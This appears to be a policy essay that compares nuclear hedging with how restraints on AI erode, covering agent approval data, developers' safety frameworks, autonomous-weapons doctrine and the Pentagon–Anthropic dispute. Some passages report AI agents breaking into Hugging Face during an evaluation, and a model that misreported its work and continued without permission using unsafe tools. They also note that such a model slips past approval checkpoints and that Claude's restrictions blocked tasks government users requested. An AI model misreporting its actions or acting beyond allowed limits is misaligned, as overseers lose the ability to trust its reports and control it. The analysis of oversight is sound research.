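Their alliances with the United States restrain Japan and South Korea, but also give them a reason to talk about building nuclear weapons. Narang finds that whenever Japan's security has worsened, its leaders have hinted at going nuclear and Washington has reaffirmed its protection. Fuhrmann, discussing *Influence Without Arms* (2024), quoted an unnamed Japanese defence official who predicted that if a North Korean missile hit Japan, "the process of building nuclear weapons will begin". Such statements may reveal a real plan or be a way to get reassurance from an ally. South Korea's earlier record is more worrying. A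 review of Narang from NDU Press (2024) groups South Korea with Taiwan as a state for which secrecy was the only route to a bomb.

Gallup Korea polled 1,001 adults in late August 2026 and found 65 per cent in favour of South Korea having nuclear weapons and 30 per cent against, according to 김 (2026), in *국민 65% "핵무기 보유해야"… 사관학교 통합엔 58% 반대*. But respondents can support a bomb in a poll without risking the country's alliance, which South Korea could lose by building one. In an American survey at about the same time, 71 per cent opposed a South Korean bomb, although 58 per cent supported the country's plan for nuclear-powered submarines, according to The Korea Times' *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026).

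Japan's restraint also depends partly on South Korea's, and vice versa. *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026) reports survey findings that if either country acquired nuclear weapons first, support for acquiring them could rise rapidly in the other.

Japan and South Korea both look more like insurance hedgers than states with settled restraint. Japan could probably build a bomb sooner, while demand for one is more open in South Korea. If Washington lets South Korea enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, the gap in how quickly they could build a bomb will shrink, even if South Korea's intentions stay the same.

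### How Brazil stopped hedging

Brazil gave up its weapons option but kept its enrichment technology. In 1978, under military rule, officials wrote in a secret National Security Council document that nuclear latency "increases the political, economic bargaining power of the country", as Fuhrmann reports. Brazil also dug two shafts for nuclear tests, presumably for what it would have called peaceful explosions, which the 1967 regional treaty allowed even if the devices resembled weapons. It never tested a device, and it sealed a shaft in 1990.

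By then both Brazil's politics and its relations with Argentina, its main rival, had changed. Military rule ended in 1985, and the 1988 constitution limited nuclear activity to peaceful purposes. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina, which had its own enrichment programme, created a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear material. Each could now see that the other was not preparing a bomb, which removed a reason to prepare one itself. Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1998.

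It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because civilian leaders wanted better relations with Argentina, and better relations weakened the military's case for a bomb. Sweden gave up its option in different circumstances. According to Levite and Dalton, its exploration of nuclear weapons in the 1950s had brought it American help with civilian nuclear energy and a tacit promise of protection.

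RSIS lists Brazil among the states that enrich uranium under safeguards and have no intention of building weapons. Yet Brazil has long declined to adopt the Additional Protocol, and it is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. An analyst who looked only at those two facts might conclude that Brazil is hedging.

### The signs and their AI counterparts

The table lists five signs of hedging, with an innocent explanation for each.

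| Nuclear sign | Innocent explanation | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| More capacity than civilian use requires | Security of fuel supply, or demand that never arrived | A system built to run without its approval step |
| Work on warheads or delivery systems | Conventional missiles or space rockets | Tests run without approval, especially on live accounts |
| Resistance to inspection | Trade secrets, or fear of attack | Refusing outsiders access to settings and logs |
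| Conditional wording | Honesty about a real danger, or a request for reassurance | Exceptions for emergencies, or a promise that depends on rivals' conduct |
| Public debate about leaving | Ordinary democratic argument | Executives or large customers calling for the rule to end |

There is good evidence that some of the AI counterparts exist, but hardly any that they predict a reversal. Systems built to run without approval are common. Codex can run this way, and some weapons have an autonomous mode that an operator can select. Claude Code offered auto mode as an option before Anthropic made it the default. But Anthropic had not promised to keep the old default, and we cannot tell from one example how many companies offer such an option and never change the default.

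Developers also routinely test coding agents without a person approving each step, because a test of hundreds of tasks would otherwise take too long. Such tests are therefore weak evidence of a company's plans. A trial in which an agent made real payments unattended would be stronger evidence, though this is an inference from the nuclear case.

Some AI developers' safety frameworks allow the company to relax a safeguard if a competitor releases a comparable system without one, much like a country's promise not to build nuclear weapons as long as its rival has none. The importance of emergency exceptions, refused access and calls to end the rule is also inferred from nuclear history.

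Levite and Dalton's consistency test may be the easiest to apply to a company, because real human approval requires staff. Suppose agents make 10,000 requests a day and a proper review takes one minute. Reviewing every request would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight hours each. If the company employs three reviewers, people are probably not reviewing most requests properly, even if its policy requires it. The cohesion test would involve checking whether separate preparations fit together. A payment connection, an unattended trial and a plan to reassign the reviewers would together be much stronger evidence of hedging than any one of them.

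### False alarms and missed cases

Levite (2019) argues in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* that intelligence estimates and academic studies often attributed an intention to build nuclear weapons to states that had little or no desire for them. Analysts had not seriously considered other reasons for activities that looked military.

False alarms are likely whenever few states are planning to arm. If a share h of latent states are planning it, and a sign appears in a share s of those and a share f of the others, then

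share of states showing the sign that plan to arm = h·s / [h·s + (1 − h)·f].

Suppose one latent state in ten is planning to arm, and a sign appears in 80 per cent of those states and 30 per cent of the rest. Then only 23 per cent of the states that show the sign are planning to arm. Among states that show three such signs, each independent of the others, the figure rises to 68 per cent. Real signs are rarely independent, though. A dangerous neighbour can cause a state to build missiles, restrict inspectors and debate nuclear weapons all at once, even if the state has no plan to arm.

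Scholars can disagree about a country's intentions even decades later. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count Spain among the five latent states, out of 32, that never had a weapons programme. But Fuhrmann cites a 1987 *El País* report that Spanish officials saw their ability to build a bomb as a powerful deterrent against countries in North Africa. Spain may have hedged without starting a programme. Whitlark and Mehta also find that security concerns, more than energy needs, generally lead states to acquire latency, so a civilian explanation may be true but incomplete. They add that a state that isn't hedging may find that hard to prove.

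The opposite mistake can be more dangerous. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site, before South Africa had produced any highly enriched uranium. Under pressure from both, it did not carry out a test, which removed the most visible sign of the programme, but it secretly went on to build a handful of weapons. If Narang is right that most future attempts will be secret, public debate and conditional wording will do little to reveal them, because a government hiding a programme has strong reason to sound committed to restraint.

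### When preparing to reverse is prudent

A party can prepare to drop a restraint and still sincerely hope to keep it. According to Levite and Dalton, many states agreed to give up nuclear weapons only because the treaty let them keep the option of acquiring them in an extreme emergency. A government can also use that option to satisfy its hawks, who might otherwise demand a bomb immediately.

AI companies can have similar reasons. A hospital might need its software to keep working if the approval system failed during a crisis. A company that has promised human approval might also want the ability to follow quickly if a rival breaks the same promise, because that ability would discourage the rival from breaking it first.

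Being prepared has its own risks. Levite and Dalton warn that reaching the threshold can create pressure to go further, and that technical staff may do so without their leaders' knowledge. Staff who maintain an emergency mode could likewise start using it to meet ordinary deadlines.

Levite and Dalton argue that threshold states should accept greater transparency in return for keeping their option. An AI company could do the same by naming in advance the emergencies that would justify its emergency mode, notifying customers whenever the mode starts, and having it switch off after a day. These conditions would be a small burden for a company that only wanted insurance, but a greater obstacle to one waiting for a chance to drop the rule. Even that company might accept them while its agents were still too unreliable to work alone.

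## Assessing restraints on commercial AI

Two commercial restraints have a long enough public record to assess: the rule that a person approves an agent's actions, and a developer's promise to withhold a model or one of its uses.

### Human approval of an agent's actions

Anthropic's February 2026 study, which introduced the term "deployment overhang", is also the best evidence of how people use approval. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code because it is the company's own product. It also took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single requests by the model to use a tool) from the public API, through which customers connect their own software to Claude. Claude classified the records because privacy rules kept staff from reading them.

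More experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions one by one. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20 per cent of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

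The median turn took about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat as new users arrived. People who run 750 sessions within a few months were probably keener on agents from the start, so experience may explain only part of the difference between them and less experienced users.

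Anthropic inferred the overhang largely from how smoothly the longest turns grew. The steady rise suggests that people were also learning to use abilities the models already had, because better models alone should have made the length jump with each release. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 a session.

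The study also mentions an estimate by METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The difference between the five hours and the 45 minutes does not measure the overhang, because METR's figure is how long a person would need and Anthropic's is how long the model ran. A model that did five hours of human work in 45 minutes could be using all the ability METR found. The evidence that an overhang exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of its size.

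On the public API, 73 per cent of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for the most complex. Anthropic regards these figures as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, for example when an agent was moderating a message that somebody had written. Claude may also have missed some involvement, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic cannot see. Being involved is a much weaker condition than approving each action.

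Anthropic also has no reliable way to link a customer's separate API requests into sessions. If a customer has one agent look up an invoice, another change the bank details and a third make the payment, Anthropic may see three routine requests. It could measure the time between approvals in Claude Code, but it could not enforce a limit on that time for agents its customers have built, and it may not even notice when approval of those agents' actions has stopped.

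### Erosion or a new form of supervision

Anthropic interprets the February figures as a change in how people supervise. In its view, new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A less comfortable interpretation is that people stop checking because they get tired of it.

The rise in interruptions supports Anthropic's view less than it first appears to. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of turns alone. Only 32 per cent of all interruptions supplied missing context or a correction. In another 17 per cent, users stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Sometimes they stopped it because they had what they needed. If experienced users interrupt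 for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or a correction in about 3 per cent of turns (0.09 × 0.32).

Later data better support Anthropic's view. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do the work. Claude took about ten actions per prompt. However, the analysis excludes non-interactive use, which makes up a substantial share of activity and is where a person is least likely to be watching.

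Permission prompts provided little restraint by the summer. Anthropic reported in August that users approved 97 per cent of them, although they rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Among people using Claude Code from the command line, 49.5 per cent had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to cover almost any command.

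Most commands are harmless, so a 97 per cent approval rate is not alarming in itself. Anthropic therefore tested whether people notice the dangerous ones. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 per cent. Their refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

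Humans stopped only six commands that auto mode would have let through, so requiring human approval as well as the automated check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The true gap between auto mode and human reviewers may be smaller than measured, because the testers were not risking their own code and Anthropic was using the results to justify a change to its own product. However, the gap would have to be far smaller to justify the old prompts.

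The default settings then changed to match what users were already doing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the old manual default caused "approval fatigue". The company introduced auto mode as an option on 24 March, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it the default less than five months later. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

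Requiring users to approve each action does badly on all four questions. A user can drop the requirement in seconds, and outsiders learn that this has happened mainly when the provider chooses to publish figures. Little time is left to respond, since OpenAI's Codex also has an automated review mode and no company is waiting for another to move first. The requirement prevents fewer accidents than people assumed, and dropping it saves time every day. In commercial coding tools, this restraint is better described as lapsed than fragile. People still supervise plans and finished work, but a model now does much of the checking in between.

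A rule requiring approval only for irreversible actions has better prospects. In the February data, only 0.8 per cent of actions on the API appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 1,000 actions a day would need eight approvals, few enough for someone to read properly. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also argued in February that regulators should not require approval of every action. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that position because it sells agents, but its experiment supports the position.

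### Promises to withhold a model

Developers' promises to hold back dangerous models are mostly in their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before the right safeguards are ready. It also lists plans for updating the policies, so a framework that makes such a promise usually includes a way to change it.

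OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The company could therefore abandon these restraints in a single meeting.

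In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

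Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment, first made in September 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. A February 2026 rewrite of the policy removed that commitment. Semafor reported that one executive saw no sense in making such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

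Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. The policy still includes some commitments to delay, but these depend on where Anthropic's competitors stand and apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those able to replace the company's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

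| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads, and no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, while the lead lasts |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
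| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No specific commitment to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last row follows from what the other three leave out and describes the situation in which a promise would matter most. In its defence, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could do less safety research. This is a serious argument, and it has the same structure as Gan's model, in which waiting while a rival advances is the worst outcome. It also means that Anthropic dropped the old promise at the prospect of having to fall behind to keep it. The company acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

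Leaders change too, which Patell and Guest called the type shift problem. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated rewriting the policy, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments.

Anthropic has changed the policy seven times since the start of 2025, and not every revision loosened it. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The board must approve any change after consulting the trust. But Anthropic can publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no notice, whereas a state withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice.

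### What companies have actually held back

OpenAI has recently accepted delays and extra computing demands. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Early evidence also suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Monitoring was using roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covered.

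OpenAI paused although no rival had agreed to do the same, which is evidence against the view that competition rules out any unilateral pause. The pause was short, however, and followed an embarrassing incident. Smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI chose when to tell the public.

OpenAI's later decision about GPT-6.1 Astra went further. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the model's release, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less reliable than its predecessor. She said it was not always honest about what it had done and would continue a task without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet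 the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

The second fault also affects human approval. An approval prompt stops an agent only at the points where the software requires approval, and a model that tends to exceed its instructions will look for ways to continue between those points.

OpenAI made a sacrifice by shelving the model, which was better than earlier ones at finishing long tasks alone. But customers do not want an agent that misreports its work, so the company also had a commercial reason to hold it back. The delay was also brief. OpenAI turned to improving later models, which it expected to be even more capable, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The episode is encouraging evidence of how OpenAI treats a faulty product, but weaker evidence of whether it would hold back a reliable, profitable model that was dangerous if misused.

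For that kind of danger, developers have mostly withheld particular uses of a model and sold the others. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planned to limit the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers, then widen access for defensive work. Anthropic offers one model as two products (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which must apply for access.

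Fable's safeguards are a technical restraint on customers but a matter of policy for Anthropic, which already has the unrestricted version and decides who qualifies for it. This arrangement is more likely to last than withholding the whole model, because Anthropic still earns money from nearly everything the model can do. A powerful customer can still contest the terms, as the Pentagon did.

How quickly outsiders would notice a breach depends on what the developer promised. Everyone can see a public launch, and customers would soon notice if a restriction were removed. A promise not to train a model, or not to use it inside the company, is much harder to check. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. It published one review of the original text and another anticipating Anthropic's changes, so readers can see what outside criticism altered. OpenAI's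 *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November, in which four outside organisations assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from within. With such access, assessors could discover an internal breach in weeks if their remit covers it.

### How long a withheld capability stays scarce

A capability that one firm withholds stays unavailable only until someone else supplies it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest source to control because nobody can recall the copies.

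Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used general benchmark scores to estimate that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer gap in October.

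Both estimates need an adjustment before they apply to a withheld model. Raschka's starts from models the public can already use, and a withheld model may be ahead of those. If it is ahead by u months, open-weight models trail the public ones by ℓ months, and another company will release an equivalent in r months, then

time the capability stays scarce ≈ the smaller of r and u + ℓ.

Suppose a company withholds a model that is two months ahead of anything on sale. If open-weight models trail public models by three months, open-weight developers would match it in about five months. If the dangerous ability is in cybersecurity and Epoch AI's lag is also measured from public models, they would need eight or nine months. If a rival released an equivalent model after two months, the ability would stop being scarce then, whatever the open-weight lag.

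The formula assumes a constant gap, but the gap may change. Some developers train their models on the outputs of stronger ones. They cannot do this with a model that outsiders cannot query, so withholding a model could widen the gap. Models with similar average scores may also differ in their ability to do a particular dangerous task.

A delay of several months can still be valuable if organisations that defend software get the model first, because they can find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Withholding a model achieves much less if the company leaves the time unused.

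The lag is also a rough guide to how long the present version of OpenAI's promise will apply, as well as to how long it will be useful. OpenAI's 2025 clause covers the case where another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An open-weight model with dangerous abilities and removable safeguards is close to that description, and once one appeared, OpenAI could begin the steps that would let it relax its own rules.

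### What disclosure laws add

State laws now give these promises some legal force. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also bars them from retaliating against whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act also requires developers to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

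The main gain is that violations would be easier to detect. A company that secretly ignored its published framework would be breaking the law, and an employee who noticed would have some protection in reporting it. Publication could also strengthen promises that depend on what rivals do. Anthropic has committed to matching careful competitors only when it has strong evidence of how careful they are, and it expects to often lack enough information.

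The laws do much less to restrain a company that openly changes its policy. California lets a developer revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The developer, not the state, decides which models are too dangerous to release. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

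Companies can also keep their legal promises separate from their voluntary ones. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new requirements in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). It leaves practices that go beyond the law to the older Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic likewise plans to use separate documents where legal requirements differ from its policy. Regulators may therefore find the strictest promises hardest to enforce. Illinois will add annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but auditors can only check a company against the rules that apply to it at the time.

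A company's promise to withhold a model is a stronger restraint than requiring approval for each action, because a public release is easy to see and the company may lose little by waiting. Even so, such a promise lasts only months. Anyone relying on one should find out which rival's release would change the company's position, and have their own defences ready before that release.

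## Assessing restraints on AI in weapons

Restraints on military AI can come under much greater pressure than restraints on business AI. Dropping human approval saves a business time, but it may let an army keep fighting after the enemy has cut the link between a weapon and its operator.

### What American doctrine requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected.

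Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes an American government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the type of warfare. A commander who decides when, where and why to release a weapon may have exercised enough judgement, even if the weapon then finds its own targets. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports.

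Most of the policy's requirements are procedural. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask for new instructions. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces receive it.

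Some autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, including supervised ones that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at incoming objects rather than people. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, including AI agents that attack computer networks.

### Autonomy as a setting

Some weapons have had an optional autonomous mode for decades. A warship's crew can set Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects the ship from missiles, to detect, track and shoot at a target by itself, or to wait for an operator's order before firing.

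The directive handles such weapons fairly well at the design stage. A weapon with both modes counts as autonomous and needs the senior review unless an exemption applies, even if its owner expects to use only the other mode. Adding an autonomous mode to an existing weapon also triggers the review. But once officials have approved both modes, commanders and operators choose between them.

For some weapons, the difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous depends on how the crew uses them rather than on a setting. A homing missile that finds its target after launch is semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that make it likely the missile will detect only the target they chose. If the crew fired the same missile into an area full of possible targets, the missile would in effect be selecting among them.

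### Jamming in Ukraine

The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers by video sent over radio. A jammer can break that link, often in the last few hundred metres, and the drone then misses. Both armies in Ukraine have looked for ways round jamming. The table sorts the main ones by the American definitions, which do not bind either army.

| Method | What happens under jamming | Likely status under the directive |
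|---|---|---|
| Pilot steers by radio throughout | The drone is usually lost | Outside it, as a manually guided munition |
| Pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable | Nothing, as there is no radio link to jam | The same |
| Pilot picks a target and software flies the last stretch | The drone continues to that target | Semi-autonomous |
| Software searches an area and picks the target | The drone continues and chooses | Autonomous |

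In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. At that rate, each hit would take fewer than two drones instead of five to ten. These are rough estimates, but even a much smaller improvement would matter to an army short of drones and pilots.

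The value of the software depends on how much the enemy jams. Suppose a share j of drones lose their link before impact, a pilot with a working link hits with probability h, and software finishing the attack alone hits with probability a. Then

hit rate with a pilot only = (1 − j) × h

hit rate with software as a backup = (1 − j) × h + j × a.

If h is 60 per cent and a is 40 per cent, the hit rate under light jamming (j = 20 per cent) is 48 per cent without the software and 56 per cent with it. Under heavy jamming (j = 80 per cent), it is 12 per cent without the software and 44 per cent with it. The software is less accurate than the pilot in both cases, but under heavy jamming it nearly quadruples the number of hits. The enemy therefore controls how many hits are lost to the restraint, which has no real parallel in commercial AI.

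An army can get most of this gain while a person still picks the target. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 Pentagon-funded guidance kits that let a drone keep tracking a target despite jamming. Fibre-optic cable, which both armies were using widely by 2025, keeps the pilot in control throughout the flight, though it adds weight and limits range. Jamming alone therefore does not force an army to let software choose whom to attack.

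Searching for targets autonomously is the next step for drones, because a drone that loses its link before the pilot has found a target is otherwise useless. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets using AI. A country at war has reasons to exaggerate what its enemy is doing, but the claim came with an analysis of the drone's components. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that fully autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread development, and that their expected benefit was being able to operate where communications are degraded or blocked. By November, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots was saying that armed forces were deploying autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

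Investigators can learn from a captured drone what its software can do, but they may not be able to tell which mode its operator selected on other flights. Hidden software changes are also hard to verify.

### How long the doctrine is likely to last

The phrase about human judgement has been in the directive since the first version in 2012, and CNAS (2023), an American think tank, noted that the 2023 revision left it unchanged. But the phrase is easy to keep because it is flexible enough to permit autonomous weapons.

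The rules around it are less secure. *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which Donald Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews to keep up with changes in AI, so the executive branch can rewrite its own restraint every year. The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it aims to have operating by October 2027, according to a 30 November memo reported in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

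Congress would be the first to notice a formal change to the directive. The defence secretary must tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed, and notify Congress of any waiver. These duties do little to help a foreign rival notice a change. The United States has also said that it may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do, so American restraint would probably end if a rival developed them.

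Legislation could make the restraint harder to drop. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. It would write the review process into law, require that operators be able to intervene or stop a weapon, and require weapons to record how they selected targets. Those records could reveal unauthorised use afterwards. However, the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the House committee's version leaves far more to the Pentagon. The Senate draft also relies on the Pentagon's testing office, whose proposed budget for the year was down by two-thirds.

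A rule that people choose each target does poorly on the four questions. Commanders can switch modes within seconds to let a weapon choose its own targets, enemies cannot see the switch, and each side can respond mainly by doing the same. The rule is unlikely to survive a long war with heavy jamming. Rules on testing, and on how far and how long a weapon may search for targets, are more likely to last because commanders also want weapons that attack only the intended targets. Their weak point is the waiver for urgent need, which officials are most likely to use during war.

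### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can forbid a use that its government customer permits. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but would not allow Claude to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

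The dispute began when Anthropic reportedly asked how the Pentagon was using Claude, which had reportedly been used in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Pentagon officials worried that Anthropic might try to limit uses it objected to. On 9 January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the appeals court's opinion, says that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

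Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had acted under two different laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as quoted in TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. The court also found that the government had kept working closely with Anthropic after calling it a threat. Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing business with the company.

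On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, adds that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, rather than because of the company's support for regulating AI.

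On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, with no need to show hostility or a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also says that Hegseth did not give the notice and chance to respond that the law requires, though the majority had found both adequate. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the two judgments together keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems but do not support banning it from the rest of government.

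### What the customer's power means for the restraint

The Pentagon has a serious argument for its position. Armed forces that build a model into their planning need to know that it will work during an operation, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how a country fights. This is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason for the label at issue in the lawsuits, which also affects the supplier's other customers.

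Anthropic kept its terms despite a designation that it says has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract, so a supplier that considered only the contract would have greatly underestimated the cost of refusing. The case is evidence that a company can hold to a restraint under severe pressure, though a smaller or less profitable one might not have survived.

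The refusal did much less to restrain the Pentagon, which already had contracts with three other leading developers. A contract term can limit a customer for long only if other suppliers insist on the same term or the product is hard to replace. The Pentagon allowed 180 days for removing Claude, which suggests that replacing it took some work, but such work only delays a determined customer.

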